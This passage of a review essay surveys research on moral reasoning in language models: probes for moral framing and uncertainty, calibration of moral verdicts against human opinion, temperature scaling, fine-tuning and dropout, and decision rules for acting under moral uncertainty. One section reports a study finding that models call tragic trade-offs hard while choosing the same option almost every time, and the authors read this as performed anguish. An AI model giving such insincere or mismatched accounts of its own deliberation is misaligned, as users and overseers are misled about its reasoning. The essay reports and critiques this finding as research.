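In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) looked for a different distinction, between rule-based and outcome-based framings of moral questions, in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Half of the questions asked whether an act was acceptable given some social rule, and the other half asked the same thing "considering the outcomes". Each half contained equal numbers of acts labelled acceptable and unacceptable in the source datasets, so that a probe could learn the framing without also learning the verdict.

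On questions of this form, one direction correlated with the framing at 0.88 to 0.98 and another with the verdict at 0.86 to 0.91, and each hardly correlated with the other property. The framing probe was 100% accurate on held-out questions, but so was a classifier that only counted words, because the held-out questions used the same templates as the training questions.

Shi therefore wrote 32 new questions without the templates. The word-counting classifiers fell to chance on these. The probe fell to 0.594, or 19 of 32 correct, and someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 19% of the time. A simple detector with a hand-made list of keywords scored 0.750. On this evidence, the direction mostly tracks how the training questions were worded. Shi accepts part of this and claims only "sensitivity" to styles of reasoning.

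Adding the framing direction still moved answers about 2.3 times as far as adding random directions of the same size. Removing it had almost no selective effect, and its strength did not predict which style of reasoning a model used when the prompt was neutral. Adding a direction can therefore change a model's answers even if that direction does not normally determine them.

### Looking for moral uncertainty

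None of the work so far shows whether a model has anything like a credence in a moral theory. The nearest evidence comes from Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*. They trained a separate probe on each of the five parts of ETHICS and looked for scenarios on which the deontology and utilitarianism probes confidently disagreed. Their conflict score is

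C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u),

where p_d and p_u are the two probes' probabilities and each confidence c is 2|p − 0.5|. If the probes output 0.9 and 0.1, both confidences are 0.8 and C is 0.64. If one outputs 0.9 and the other 0.5, the second has no confidence and C is 0.

The researchers then asked each model about scenarios with high and low scores, ten times per scenario, and calculated the entropy of its choices. The models' choices tended to vary more when the probes disagreed, with a correlation between conflict and entropy of 0.362 in Mistral 7B, 0.290 in Qwen2.5 7B and 0.317 in Llama 3.3 70B.

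We would see this if a model were uncertain between two moral theories, but there are simpler explanations. Xu and colleagues did not control for difficulty, and a confusingly written scenario could disrupt both the probes and the answers. They also compared only the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores, which makes a correlation look stronger than it is across all scenarios.

The same researchers later found that rephrasing a scenario often changed the probes' output. Steering the model along the probes' directions changed whether it preferred option A or option B, but did not make its ethical judgments more accurate.

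The names of the probes are misleading too. The "utilitarianism" probe was trained on comparisons of how pleasant experiences are, so its output has no clear meaning when a scenario is about an excuse. These probes also tended to give confident outputs on unfamiliar kinds of questions, even when they were wrong. So when two probes give opposite outputs, it doesn't necessarily mean that the two theories disagree about the case.

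In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had models answer moral questions in four written steps. Another language model divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. The theory with the most points changed in 55 to 58% of transitions between steps. Probes on the activations of two models with about 70 billion parameters predicted the division of points with 17 to 22% less error than a baseline that used only the step number.

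A probe that outputs "40% duty, 30% consequences" predicts which considerations a step mentions. These percentages resemble credences, but a committed utilitarian can discuss duties at length before rejecting them. The mix of theories over a whole answer was nearly even, with an entropy of 93 to 94% of the maximum. Huang and colleagues interpret this as real engagement with several theories rather than noise, but a scorer that could not tell the theories apart would also spread its points evenly.

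One result does suggest that the mixture matters. Persuasion was 1.29 times as likely to change answers whose leading theory kept shifting. Steering did not clearly support this, because it strengthened the link between consistency and accuracy in one model and removed it in the other.

A convincing trace of moral uncertainty would have to pass stricter tests, and no study here has tried all of them. The trace should stay the same when the wording changes. It should rise in the case of the dying mother, where moral theories conflict, but not in a case that is hard only because the medical facts are unclear. Giving the model a good argument for one theory should shift both the trace and the model's verdicts on other cases where the theories disagree.

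### How far do the results carry over to stronger models?

These results all come from the activations of models with published weights and no more than 72 billion parameters. Outside researchers usually can't read the activations of the strongest commercial models, so they have to extrapolate from trends in size and training.

Some findings are stable across the model sizes tested. The average cosine between foundations was about the same in OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Liga and colleagues found heads used to judge both morals and manners in all 14 models they tested, from three families. Larger models probably also contain readable moral information and shared components for judging both kinds of conduct.

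These details vary too much between models to extrapolate to the strongest ones. In Llama 3.1, the moral directions separated posts about equally well at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but in Qwen2.5 the larger models had weaker and less stable directions. Huang and colleagues found that the best layer for reading ethical theories was layer 63 of 81 in one model and layer 17 of 81 in another of nearly the same size. Developers' further training strengthened moral directions in some model families and weakened them in others, and the strongest models have had much more of this training.

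Most of these experiments also have the model answer immediately, and read or change the activation just before the answer. Strong models often write long chains of reasoning first, so a consideration can affect the verdict through that text as well as through a direction at one layer. If the model had already written that the patient was in pain, removing a care direction at the last token would do little to change the verdict.

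## Are models as confident on moral questions as they should be?

Whatever happens inside a network, users see a verdict given with more or less confidence. GPT-4, for example, strongly favored refusing to help the dying mother, although the public is divided on the question. Anyone who calls GPT-4 overconfident here has to say what probability would have been right.

### Three standards

The easiest standard to apply is the current judgment distribution, the shares of people who would give each verdict today. A survey can estimate it once someone has chosen the population. Using this standard to assess a model's forecasts of opinion requires no ethical assumptions, but applying it to the model's own verdicts requires a reason why confidence in a verdict should be only as high as the share of people who would give it.

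A second standard is what people would judge after learning the facts, hearing the arguments and taking time to think. The essay *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* argues that people can study this without first settling whether there are moral truths. Its questions are whether arguments could lead people to very different moral views that they were satisfied with, whether everyone would end up with the same views, and whether a different series of arguments would have led them to different ones. If people would not converge, this standard is also a distribution of views, perhaps one quite unlike today's.

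Researchers can measure a small part of this reflection by giving people arguments and asking them again, but nobody has observed where it ends. One reader of the essay objected that reasoned arguments hardly ever change people's values, and that any changes can wear off within days. Applying the standard also requires us to tell good reflection from bad, which is partly a moral question.

The third standard is moral truth, if there is any. Applying it requires an answer key. For acts that nearly everyone condemns, researchers can assume the consensus is right and use it as the key, but good calibration on those acts is weak evidence of good calibration on disputed ones.

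### Why 70% agreement is not a credence of 0.7

Suppose 70% of people call an act wrong. If a model gives "wrong" a probability q, and we score it against the verdict of a randomly chosen person, its expected log loss is

L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

This is the cross-entropy loss from training, averaged over the public. It is lowest at q = 0.7, where it equals 0.61. At q = 0.99 it is 1.39, twice the 0.69 for an uninformed answer of 0.5. Nearly all of that 1.39 comes from the 30% of people who disagree, because the loss for each of them is 4.6.

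If 70% of people polled say an act is wrong, 0.7 is the best estimate of the chance that another person will say so, but it may not be the right credence that the act is wrong. If the act is wrong, a credence of 0.99 has a log loss of 0.01 and a credence of 0.7 has a log loss of 0.36. If it isn't wrong, the losses are 4.6 and 1.2. The poll doesn't measure whether the act is wrong, so we can't use it to determine which pair of losses applies.

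A poll on whether an act is wrong might still be evidence about the answer. Suppose there is a moral truth, we start with even odds, and each person independently gets it right 60% of the time. If seven people out of ten call the act wrong, the odds that it is wrong are 1.5⁴ to 1, which gives a credence of 0.84. If 70 out of 100 do, the share is the same, but the odds are 1.5⁴⁰ to 1, or about 11 million to one. But if all 100 took their view from the same tradition, their answers might be worth little more than one person's, and the credence would be close to 0.6. The right credence depends on how reliable and how independent people's moral judgments are, and nobody has a way to measure their reliability on disputed questions.

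Most of the studies below use the first standard, so they can show that a model's answers are more or less spread out than people's, but not that its moral convictions are too strong.

### Do models hesitate where people do?

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) compared how language models and people choose between two patients who need the same kidney. In one experiment, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and each model answered the same 14 questions 60 times. People chose the less popular patient in 17.3% of answers, while the models did so in between 0.2% (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku).

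This difference alone is weak evidence of overconfidence. The 17.3% describes a group, and every person in it may have been certain. A model that gives the same answer 60 times is like one consistent person. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the spread of a model's answers matters because, in practice, a single model may answer the same kind of question repeatedly. That is a good reason to care about the spread, but it doesn't show that the spread measures doubt.

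A second version of the experiment comes closer to measuring doubt because it let people and models flip a coin instead of choosing. People did so on most of the questions. Models rarely did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin more than the others. Replacing the coin with "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" still produced little indecision. Hosseini, who led the study, suggested in *Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026) that people may express indecision because they don't want to accept responsibility for the outcome. A model that never flips a coin may therefore be uncertain but have no wish to avoid responsibility.

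The models were also sometimes confident in choices that most people rejected. When one patient was better on every count, typically more than 90% of people chose that patient, and the models did too. When the considerations conflicted, most models sometimes favored the patient most people had rejected. Making these models less confident would bring them closer to public opinion on such cases, but they would still favor the less popular patient.

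*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found a similar pattern in judgments of everyday dilemmas. Its Moral Dilemma Dataset contains 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum, which GPT-4o mini rewrote without the forum's style so that models would be less likely to recognize them. Each dilemma comes with about 32 human judgments of whether the behavior was acceptable, 51,776 in total. The researchers put each dilemma to ten models as many times as people had judged it, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from each model with the share from people.

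The GPT models, which came closest to people, differed from them by 25 percentage points on average in how they split their answers. The gap was small when nearly everyone agreed and rose to about 34 points when people were almost evenly divided. On a dilemma that splits people 50–50, a 34-point gap means the model splits its answers 84–16. Pooling the answers of all ten models reduced the gap on these closely divided dilemmas only to about 30 points. If the models had firmly favored different options, pooling should have reduced the gap much more, so they seem to lean the same way.

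### Asking about the spread directly

Both studies treat a model's repeated answers as if they came from a crowd. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that this is usually a poor way to learn what a model can predict about disagreement. They had 727 Americans rate 144 short scenarios from −4 (extremely immoral) to 4 (extremely moral). They asked each model for its own rating 500 times, and separately asked it to estimate how people's ratings would be spread.

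The direct estimates were generally closer to the real spread. GPT-5 did best when asked what share of people would choose each rating, either alone or combined with an estimated mean and standard deviation. Older models did better with other forms of the question, and GPT-3.5 estimated the shares badly. A model can therefore have information about disagreement that its verdicts don't show. The 84–16 split above shows how models answer, but they may be able to tell a user more about how divided people are if asked.

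Dillion and colleagues also asked three GPT models to rate, from 1 to 7, their confidence in their moral ratings. GPT-5 was less confident about scenarios on which people's ratings varied more, with a correlation of −0.44. But its confidence was almost unrelated to how far its rating was from the human average (−0.02), and GPT-4o mini was slightly more confident when its rating was further away (0.20). In a second test, on family values in 32 countries, Llama 3.3 70B's confidence modestly predicted its errors (−0.22), but GPT-4.1's did not.

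A model's stated confidence roughly indicates how much people disagree about a moral question, but it is a poor indication of how likely the model is to be wrong about their views. A user who reads "I'm fairly confident" can infer that the question is probably not very divisive, but not that the model's estimate of public opinion is accurate.

### When a model calls a choice hard

Models can also express doubt in ordinary words. Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu (2025), in *Crocodile Tears*, tested versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek on "tragic trade-offs", where either choice sacrifices something important. The models described these choices as difficult. Yet all four picked the same option in nearly 87% of trials, according to the Ash Center's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity — then ignore it*. They consistently favored worker safety over goods such as environmental protection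 or vocational training. In earlier research, people who were truly undecided chose roughly at random.

Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models perform anguish over decisions that a hidden ranking of values has already settled. The ranking is a reasonable inference from such uniform choices, but the charge of insincerity needs more support. A judge can find a case painful because the losing side has a real claim, and still have no doubt about the verdict. A direct test would ask each model how likely it is to choose each option and compare its answers with its actual choices. The test could also ask how likely each option is to be right.

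Evidence from outside ethics gives some reason to expect that models' stated confidence on moral questions is unreliable. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes that models' use of phrases such as "I think" and "probably" does not reliably match their internal confidence. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) describes an experiment in which models stated an average confidence of 94% across tasks, regardless of how good their explanations were.

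### Making every answer less confident

The simplest repair is temperature scaling. It divides the network's scores by a number τ before softmax turns them into probabilities. For two verdicts whose scores differ by z, the probability of the favored one becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/τ)).

A probability of 0.99 corresponds to a difference of about 4.6. Dividing this difference by τ = 5.4 reduces it to 0.85 and the probability to 0.7, which matches the public in the example above.

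The same value of τ applies to every question, so it would also lower the model's 0.99 to 0.7 for an act that everybody condemns. Scaling can't change which verdict gets the highest probability. If the model gave 0.99 to a verdict that only 30% of people share, even the best τ could only bring it close to 0.5.

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, measured how closely adjusting the temperature could bring a model's answers to the public's, using a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 1,506 questions from Pew opinion surveys. The topics included politics, religion and culture, so many of the questions concern values, though they are not moral dilemmas. The gap was measured by the Wasserstein distance, which is based on how much probability has to move, and how far along the answer scale, to turn the model's distribution into the public's.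 This distance averaged 0.22 for the original model, and the best single temperature lowered it to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature separately for each question lowered it to 0.11, but nobody could do that in practice because it requires knowing the public's answers in advance.

A model can improve on average in this way without becoming unsure about the right questions. Suppose 99% of people condemn act A and 50% condemn act B. The table shows the probability that each of three possible models assigns to "wrong".

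| | Act A | Act B | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.18 |
| Less confident about everything | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Less confident only about B | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

The second model halves the loss without distinguishing between the two acts, so its uncertainty is no better allocated than the original model's. Researchers must examine divisive and non-divisive questions separately to detect the third kind of improvement.

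### Training on the spread of opinion

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, can in principle adjust the model's answers to each question differently. Jo trained the Llama model with cross-entropy on the public's answer shares, and the distance on unseen questions fell to 0.13. That is nearly as good as choosing a separate temperature for each question would be, if that were possible. Training on one topic also helped with almost every other. For example, training on politics questions improved predictions about trust in institutions.

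The training made the model less accurate and less certain on a test of general knowledge, perhaps because the training and the test both use lettered answers. A second version, trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud*, got better at general knowledge but kept ending its jokes before the punchline. These results come from one very small model, and larger ones may be affected less.

Results on moral data are less encouraging. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Ethical Ambiguity*, Senthilkumar, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2024) trained three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the vote shares in Scruples. Cross-entropy on the pairs of actions changed as follows.

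| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 0.732 | 0.699 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.709 | 0.700 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.743 | 0.684 |

All three models improved with training, but two still scored slightly worse than the 0.693 that a program would get by answering 0.5 every time, and the third was barely better. RoBERTa, a far smaller model, had reached 0.566 with the Dirichlet-multinomial layer, so the task is learnable and the 2024 training procedure probably caused the poor scores. The three models improved more on a Dirichlet penalty, by up to 32% on the longer anecdotes, but the paper does not explain how it got the required distribution from a single probability per answer.

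GPT-4o, which the researchers did not train, had a loss of 0.669. The paper describes it as assigning about 90% probability to one of the two answers whatever the scenario. If that were exactly true, the loss would imply that about 74% of annotators agreed with its choice on average. Lowering its confidence from 0.9 to 0.74 on every pair would then have reduced the loss to 0.57, about the same as RoBERTa's. On these short comparisons, GPT-4o's main fault may have been overconfidence rather than poor judgment of what people think.

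Dickerson and colleagues tried fine-tuning as well. They used 3,960 decisions about which patient should get a kidney, made by 132 people who could flip a coin instead of choosing. Before fine-tuning, none of the four models expressed any indecision. Afterwards they often did, but in more than 60% of the cases where they flipped a coin, the person had chosen a patient. They also failed to flip a coin in more than 75% of the cases where the person had. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models had not learned when indecision is appropriate.

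These two figures can't establish that. Suppose people flip a coin 20% of the time on every pair of patients. If a model matched this rate but couldn't predict when a given person would flip, 80% of its coin flips would fall on cases where the person had chosen a patient, and it would miss 80% of the person's coin flips. A better test would compare how often people and the model flip a coin for each type of pair.

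*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* changed the prompt instead of training the models. The models had relied on a narrow set of reasons. Ten values, such as autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of the values they mentioned, while people's ten most common values made up only 35.2% of theirs. The researchers therefore counted how often people appealed to each of 60 values on a given topic. For each answer, they drew a few values at random, weighted by those frequencies, and prompted the model to judge the dilemma in light of them.

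This reduced the average gap between models and people from 22 points to 8, and from 31 points to 5 on the most divisive dilemmas. A program that always split its answers 50–50 would also miss by about 5 points when opinion lies between 50–50 and 60–40, so the second figure is less impressive than it looks. But such a program would miss by 40 points or more on dilemmas where nearly everyone agrees, so it could not have brought the overall average down to 8. The models must therefore have been uncertain largely where people disagreed. On 300 dilemmas not used to build the list of values, the gap fell from 24 points to 11.

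### Adding noise while the model runs

Kwon and colleagues tried to reduce models' confidence with attention dropout, which sets a random selection of a network's attention weights to zero. In each layer, these weights determine how much each word draws on the words before it. Engineers normally use dropout only in training, to stop a network from relying too heavily on a few connections. Kwon and colleagues left it on, at a rate of 5% or 10%, while 32 open models judged the self-driving car dilemmas from the Moral Machine experiment.

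They measured confidence on nine dimensions, such as age, species and number of lives, using 1,000 scenarios for each. Let p be the probability that a model gives to one of the two choices in a scenario, let H be the entropy formula, and let E be the average over scenarios. Then

total entropy = H(E[p]),

conditional entropy = E[H(p)],

mutual information = H(E[p]) − E[H(p)].

Total entropy is high if the model makes the two choices about equally often across all scenarios. Conditional entropy is high if the model gives both choices similar probabilities in a typical scenario. Mutual information is total entropy minus conditional entropy, and it is high if the model strongly favors one choice in each scenario but the favored choice changes between scenarios. The table shows three invented models on two scenarios.

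| | Same answer each time | Firm but varied | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| p in the first scenario | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| p in the second scenario | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Total entropy (bits) | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional entropy (bits) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The mutual information in this study comes from the same subtraction used to detect wording instability and to separate disagreement from ignorance, but here the average is over different scenarios. It doesn't measure a network's ignorance in the way dropout researchers usually do, which is to run one input many times with different noise.

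Averaged over the 32 models and nine dimensions, dropout raised total entropy and mutual information but hardly changed conditional entropy. The models' answers varied more across scenarios, but the models were about as confident as before on a typical scenario. In the table, this is a shift from the first column towards the second rather than the third.

The variety is harder to interpret. Kwon and colleagues describe mutual information as showing how much the scenario explains the decision. If each scenario was run only once, it would also include random noise that tipped a model one way in one scenario and the other way in the next. Part of the rise could also come from models favoring one position less, because the formulas define p by whether the model picks "Case 1" or "Case 2".

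Dropout tended to bring the models' preferences closer to people's, as measured by the distance described earlier between a model's nine average effects and the human ones.

| | No dropout | 5% dropout | 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.703 | 0.673 | 0.550 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.170 | 1.262 | 1.291 |

At 10%, 24 of the 32 models moved closer to people, seven moved further away and one stayed the same. Models whose mutual information rose more tended to move closer.

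Weaker preferences could produce much of this gain. More than half of the models started further from people than a model choosing at random would be (a distance of about 1.05, by the earlier rough estimate), so noise would help them merely by pushing their effects towards zero. Qwen3 1.7B's improvement from 1.808 to 1.300 fits this explanation. Noise would also help a model that started close to people, such as Llama 3.1 70B, if its preferences were in the right direction but too strong.

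Weakening a preference can't reverse it, so it doesn't explain why Qwen3 8B went from preferring to save fewer people to preferring to save more. Kwon and colleagues also had three people answer 100 questions without knowing which version of Qwen3 1.7B had produced which answers. Adding noise reduced the mean squared error between the model's answers and the people's from 0.369 to 0.263. But always answering 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can't give an error above 0.25, so the noisy model still did no better than a program with no preferences.

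A simple check is to multiply all nine of a model's original effects by the single number that brings them closest to the human effects. If dropout came no closer than that, it only weakened the model's preferences. Until someone reports this comparison, the evidence that dropout made models unsure in more appropriate places is thin. The unchanged conditional entropy counts against it, as does the study's finding that confidence depended more on the model than on the moral dimension. Most Gemma models were confident on all nine dimensions and most Llama models were relatively unsure on all nine, whereas the strength of people's preferences varies by dimension.

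Kwon and colleagues accept that dropout can move a model's judgments further from people's on particular dimensions, including age and species. They add that dropout makes individual decisions less predictable, which could be dangerous when the stakes are high. Ideally, they say, models should learn moral uncertainty from their training data.

### Showing, adopting or matching people's views

How confident a model should sound also depends on how its developers want it to handle disagreement. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works on this subject and distinguishes three aims.

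Overton pluralism, named after the range of opinions acceptable in public debate, aims to show the views that people can reasonably hold. In the example of the dying mother, the model would set out the arguments for refusing and for helping. It doesn't need to assign an overall probability to either view, but it needs good grounds for including each. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a long list of opinions is not enough, because some may have no support among real people. Presenting two views side by side can also suggest that they are equally common when 2% of the public holds one of them.

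*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tested replies that merged several sets of values. A hundred participants rated them as noticeably more pluralistic than ordinary replies and about as clear and useful. But participants preferred the merged replies in only 51.6% of comparisons, so people may not care much about seeing the range of opinion, or may not have thought it was missing from the ordinary replies.

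Under steerable pluralism, the model adopts a view that the user specifies. If the user asks what follows from the principle that killing is always wrong, the model should firmly answer that helping the mother die is wrong, even though the public is divided. A probability of 0.99 could be well calibrated. The model should be uncertain only about what the specified view implies, and that uncertainty may be considerable if the view is vague or its followers disagree.

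Distributional pluralism aims to match the share of a population that holds each view. Of the three aims, it is the only one for which 0.7 is the right output when 70% of people call an act wrong. A model can match the overall shares perfectly and still be badly wrong about groups within the population. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another group of equal size favor an option. A model that reversed the two groups would still predict the overall 50–50 split exactly. Developers therefore have to check the model's predictions for each group they want it to represent, and they need large enough samples from the smaller groups to do so.

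When 70% of people judge an act wrong, a model can also match that split in two ways. It can give verdicts at random in the same proportion, so that seven users in ten get the answer that the act is wrong, three get the answer that it isn't, and none learn that people disagree. Or it can report the 70% figure to every user, which leaves open whether the majority is right.

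## How can a system act when it is unsure which moral theory is right?

A chatbot can tell a user that people disagree about an act, but a robot or a self-driving car has to choose an action. People also often have to act when they are morally unsure. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who has £20 and could buy either a restaurant meal or four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether it would be wrong to buy the meal.

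In their framework, Alice has a credence in each of several moral theories. Each theory ranks her options by *choiceworthiness*, the strength of the reasons for choosing an option. Some theories only order the options, while others also measure how much better one is than another. A rule then combines the credences and the rankings to find the "appropriate" option, the one that a rational and conscientious person with those credences would prefer. An appropriate option can still be wrong according to the true theory.

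### Three rules and one example

Suppose a system is choosing between two acts, and two theories score them as follows.

| | Credence | First act | Second act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Theory B | 0.2 | 0 | 10 |

The simplest rule is to do whatever the most credible theory permits. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson (2022) notes that many people already do this when they call themselves Kantians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly. In this example, a system following the rule would choose the first act.

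A second rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness. It multiplies each theory's score by the credence in that theory and adds the results:

E(a) = Σ C(T) × W_T(a),

where C(T) is the credence in theory T and W_T(a) is the score T gives to act a. The first act gets 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 and the second gets 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2, so this rule picks the second act. MacAskill and colleagues defend it as the default, with departures where the expected value is not well defined.

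A third approach treats each theory as a bloc of voters whose size is the credence in that theory. Under the Borda rule, which uses only the order in which each theory ranks the acts, an act gains a point from a theory for each act it beats and loses a point for each act that beats it. *Interval-Scale Theories and Variance Voting*, a chapter of the same book, rejects this rule in favor of variance voting, which also uses the distances between scores. Variance voting subtracts each theory's average score from its scores and divides by their standard deviation, so that every theory's scores have the same spread. Theory A's scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so they become +1 and −1. Theory B's have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5, so they become −1 and +1. Weighted by credence, the first act gets 0.6 and the second −0.6.

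With only two acts, variance voting always turns a theory's scores into +1 and −1, however far apart they were. It then gives the same result as the Borda rule, and the act favored by theories with more total credence wins. The distances matter only when there are three or more acts.

### How many units of one theory equal a unit of another?

The second act wins on expected choiceworthiness only because theory B's scores are so far apart. The gap is 10, and the first act would win if it were below 4. But theory B may not determine the size of this gap. Many theories specify only the relative sizes of the differences between acts, so multiplying all the scores by the same positive number doesn't change the theory, just as a temperature is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Scores of 0 and 1 would then represent theory B equally well, and the first act would win by 0.8 to 0.2.

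Gustafsson illustrates the problem with two versions of utilitarianism, one based on total well-being and the other on average well-being. In a population of eight billion, giving one person an extra unit of well-being raises the total by 1 and the average by one eight-billionth. If a unit of average well-being counts the same as a unit of total well-being, the average version will have almost no influence on most choices. Any other exchange rate seems arbitrary.

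Some philosophers argue that many theories share a scale of choiceworthiness that is independent of any particular theory. If so, comparisons between theories are meaningful, but a programmer still has to find out where each theory's verdicts fall on that scale. Variance voting instead uses a stipulated exchange rate between theories. It gives them equal influence before weighting them by credence, but this doesn't show that the choice is equally important according to each theory.

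One could also refuse to compare the theories and follow the most probable one, but Gustafsson shows that this has a drawback. Suppose your credence is evenly split between two theories, and you know that a new argument will soon shift it to 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other. You then choose between a safe act, which scores 4 on both theories, and a risky act, which scores 5 on the theory that gained credence and 1 on the theory that lost it. If you follow the more probable theory, you will take the risky act whichever theory the argument supports.

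If the first theory is true, the argument has a 60% chance of favoring it, so the plan's expected score on that theory is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. The expected score is the same on the second theory. Always choosing the safe act would score 4 on both. You can therefore know in advance, without comparing units across theories, that following your favorite theory is the worse plan whichever theory is right. Gustafsson argues that the Borda rule and variance normalization have the same kind of problem.

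### When a theory with 1% credence decides

Expected choiceworthiness can give too much weight to the stakes. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) imagine a small firefighting robot in a burning apartment building. Somebody has collapsed in the room on the right. Four people live in the room on the left and have a 50% chance of being at home. The robot can reach only one room in time. Its utilitarian theory favors the left room, where it would save two people on average. Its deontological theory favors the right room, because it requires the robot to save a person in immediate danger.

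| | Credence | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.99 | −1 | −2 |
| Deontology | 0.01 | −10,000 | −1,000 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | −100.99 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right because of a theory to which it assigns a credence of 0.01. Szabo and colleagues call this fanaticism and prove that expected choiceworthiness is always vulnerable to it. A theory can decide the whole ranking if its scores are extreme enough, however small its credence.

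Part of the problem is again the exchange rate between the theories' scores. The researchers describe deontology's scores as a numerical proxy for the force of a duty, and nothing in the duty requires 10,000 instead of 100. If we divide both of its scores by 100, the left room scores higher, at −1.99 against −2.08. But a common scale would not remove the problem, because the stakes under some theories might really be enormous on that scale. A defender of the rule could accept the consequence, since people take precautions against disasters with a 1% chance. That defense becomes less plausible as the credence shrinks towards zero and the claimed stakes grow to compensate.

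Szabo and colleagues propose two other rules, both borrowed from statistics. A trimmed mean drops the theories that give an act its lowest and highest scores, up to a limit k on the credence dropped at each end. With k = 0.1, the robot ignores deontology and goes left. The weighted median goes further and uses only the middle score, with no more than half of the credence on either side. Szabo and colleagues prove that no theory with low credence can dominate the median in this systematic way. But a theory with a credence of 0.51 decides every case alone, whatever is at stake according to the others. They think a trimmed rule with a moderate k is probably the best compromise.

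The choice of k can then determine which act wins, as the exchange rate did before. In the example with theories A and B, the second act wins until k reaches 0.2, when theory B drops out and the first act wins.

Trimming can also select an act that scores lower than another under every theory. Suppose k is 0.1 and three theories have credences of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. One act scores −100, −90 and 0 under them, and another scores −88, −89 and 1, so the second is better under all three. The first act's lowest score comes from the theory with a credence of 0.1, so the rule drops it, and the credence-weighted average of the rest is −30. The second act's lowest score comes from the theory with a credence of 0.3, which exceeds k, so the rule keeps all three scores. Their weighted average is −34.9, so the rule selects the first act.

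### Trolley problems on a grid

Philosophers usually discuss single choices with known outcomes, but a robot chooses one small movement after another. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) therefore trained agents to make a series of choices under moral uncertainty. They used four small grid worlds based on the trolley problem. A trolley moves one square at a time towards X people. The agent can reach a switch that diverts it towards a bystander, and in some worlds it can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley. The researchers wrote each theory's scoring rule by hand. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only those harmed by the agent's own intervention.

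In their first method, Nash voting, each theory has its own sub-agent, trained to get the highest total score by that theory's standard. Every sub-agent starts with the same voting budget and at each step uses some of it to vote for or against the available moves. The system multiplies each sub-agent's votes by the credence in its theory, then makes the move with the highest total.

"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" tests Nash voting, in which a sub-agent for each moral theory gets a budget of votes in proportion to the theory's credence, the probability assigned to its being right. The sub-agents learn to vote tactically. In a single trolley problem, both sub-agents use all their votes, so the theory with more credence wins whether two people or a hundred are on the track. When the agent faced two trolley problems in a row and didn't know how many people the second would involve,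 the sub-agents learned to save votes for high stakes, and the number of people began to affect the decision. Training was also often unstable.

Nash voting failed to compromise as well. One world offers three choices, scored as follows.

| | Push the man | Divert the trolley to two people | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontology | −4 | −1 | 0 |

Diverting the trolley is nearly the best choice for utilitarianism when X is large, and it avoids the worst choice for deontology. But apart from minor glitches, Nash voting never chose it. Instead, whichever theory had slightly more credence got its first choice.

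The second method adapts variance voting. Let Q_i(s, a) be the total score that theory i expects from taking step a in situation s, given that the compromise policy will choose all the later steps. The agent takes the step with the highest value of

Σ C_i × [Q_i(s, a) − μ_i(s)] / σ_i,

where C_i is the credence in theory i, μ_i(s) is its average score over the steps available, and σ_i² is its variance, averaged over the situations the agent meets. If X is 10, the credences are equal and we calculate the variance from this one decision, pushing the man gets −0.27, doing nothing gets −0.21 and diverting the trolley gets 0.49. The trained agents also chose the compromise when the credences were close.

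They also responded to the stakes, even with only two options. Because σ_i is an average over many situations, a choice with unusually high stakes under a theory produces an unusually strong vote. The same averaging would lead to the safe act in Gustafsson's example, where the two theories have equal spreads overall but the stakes are always higher under the less credible one.

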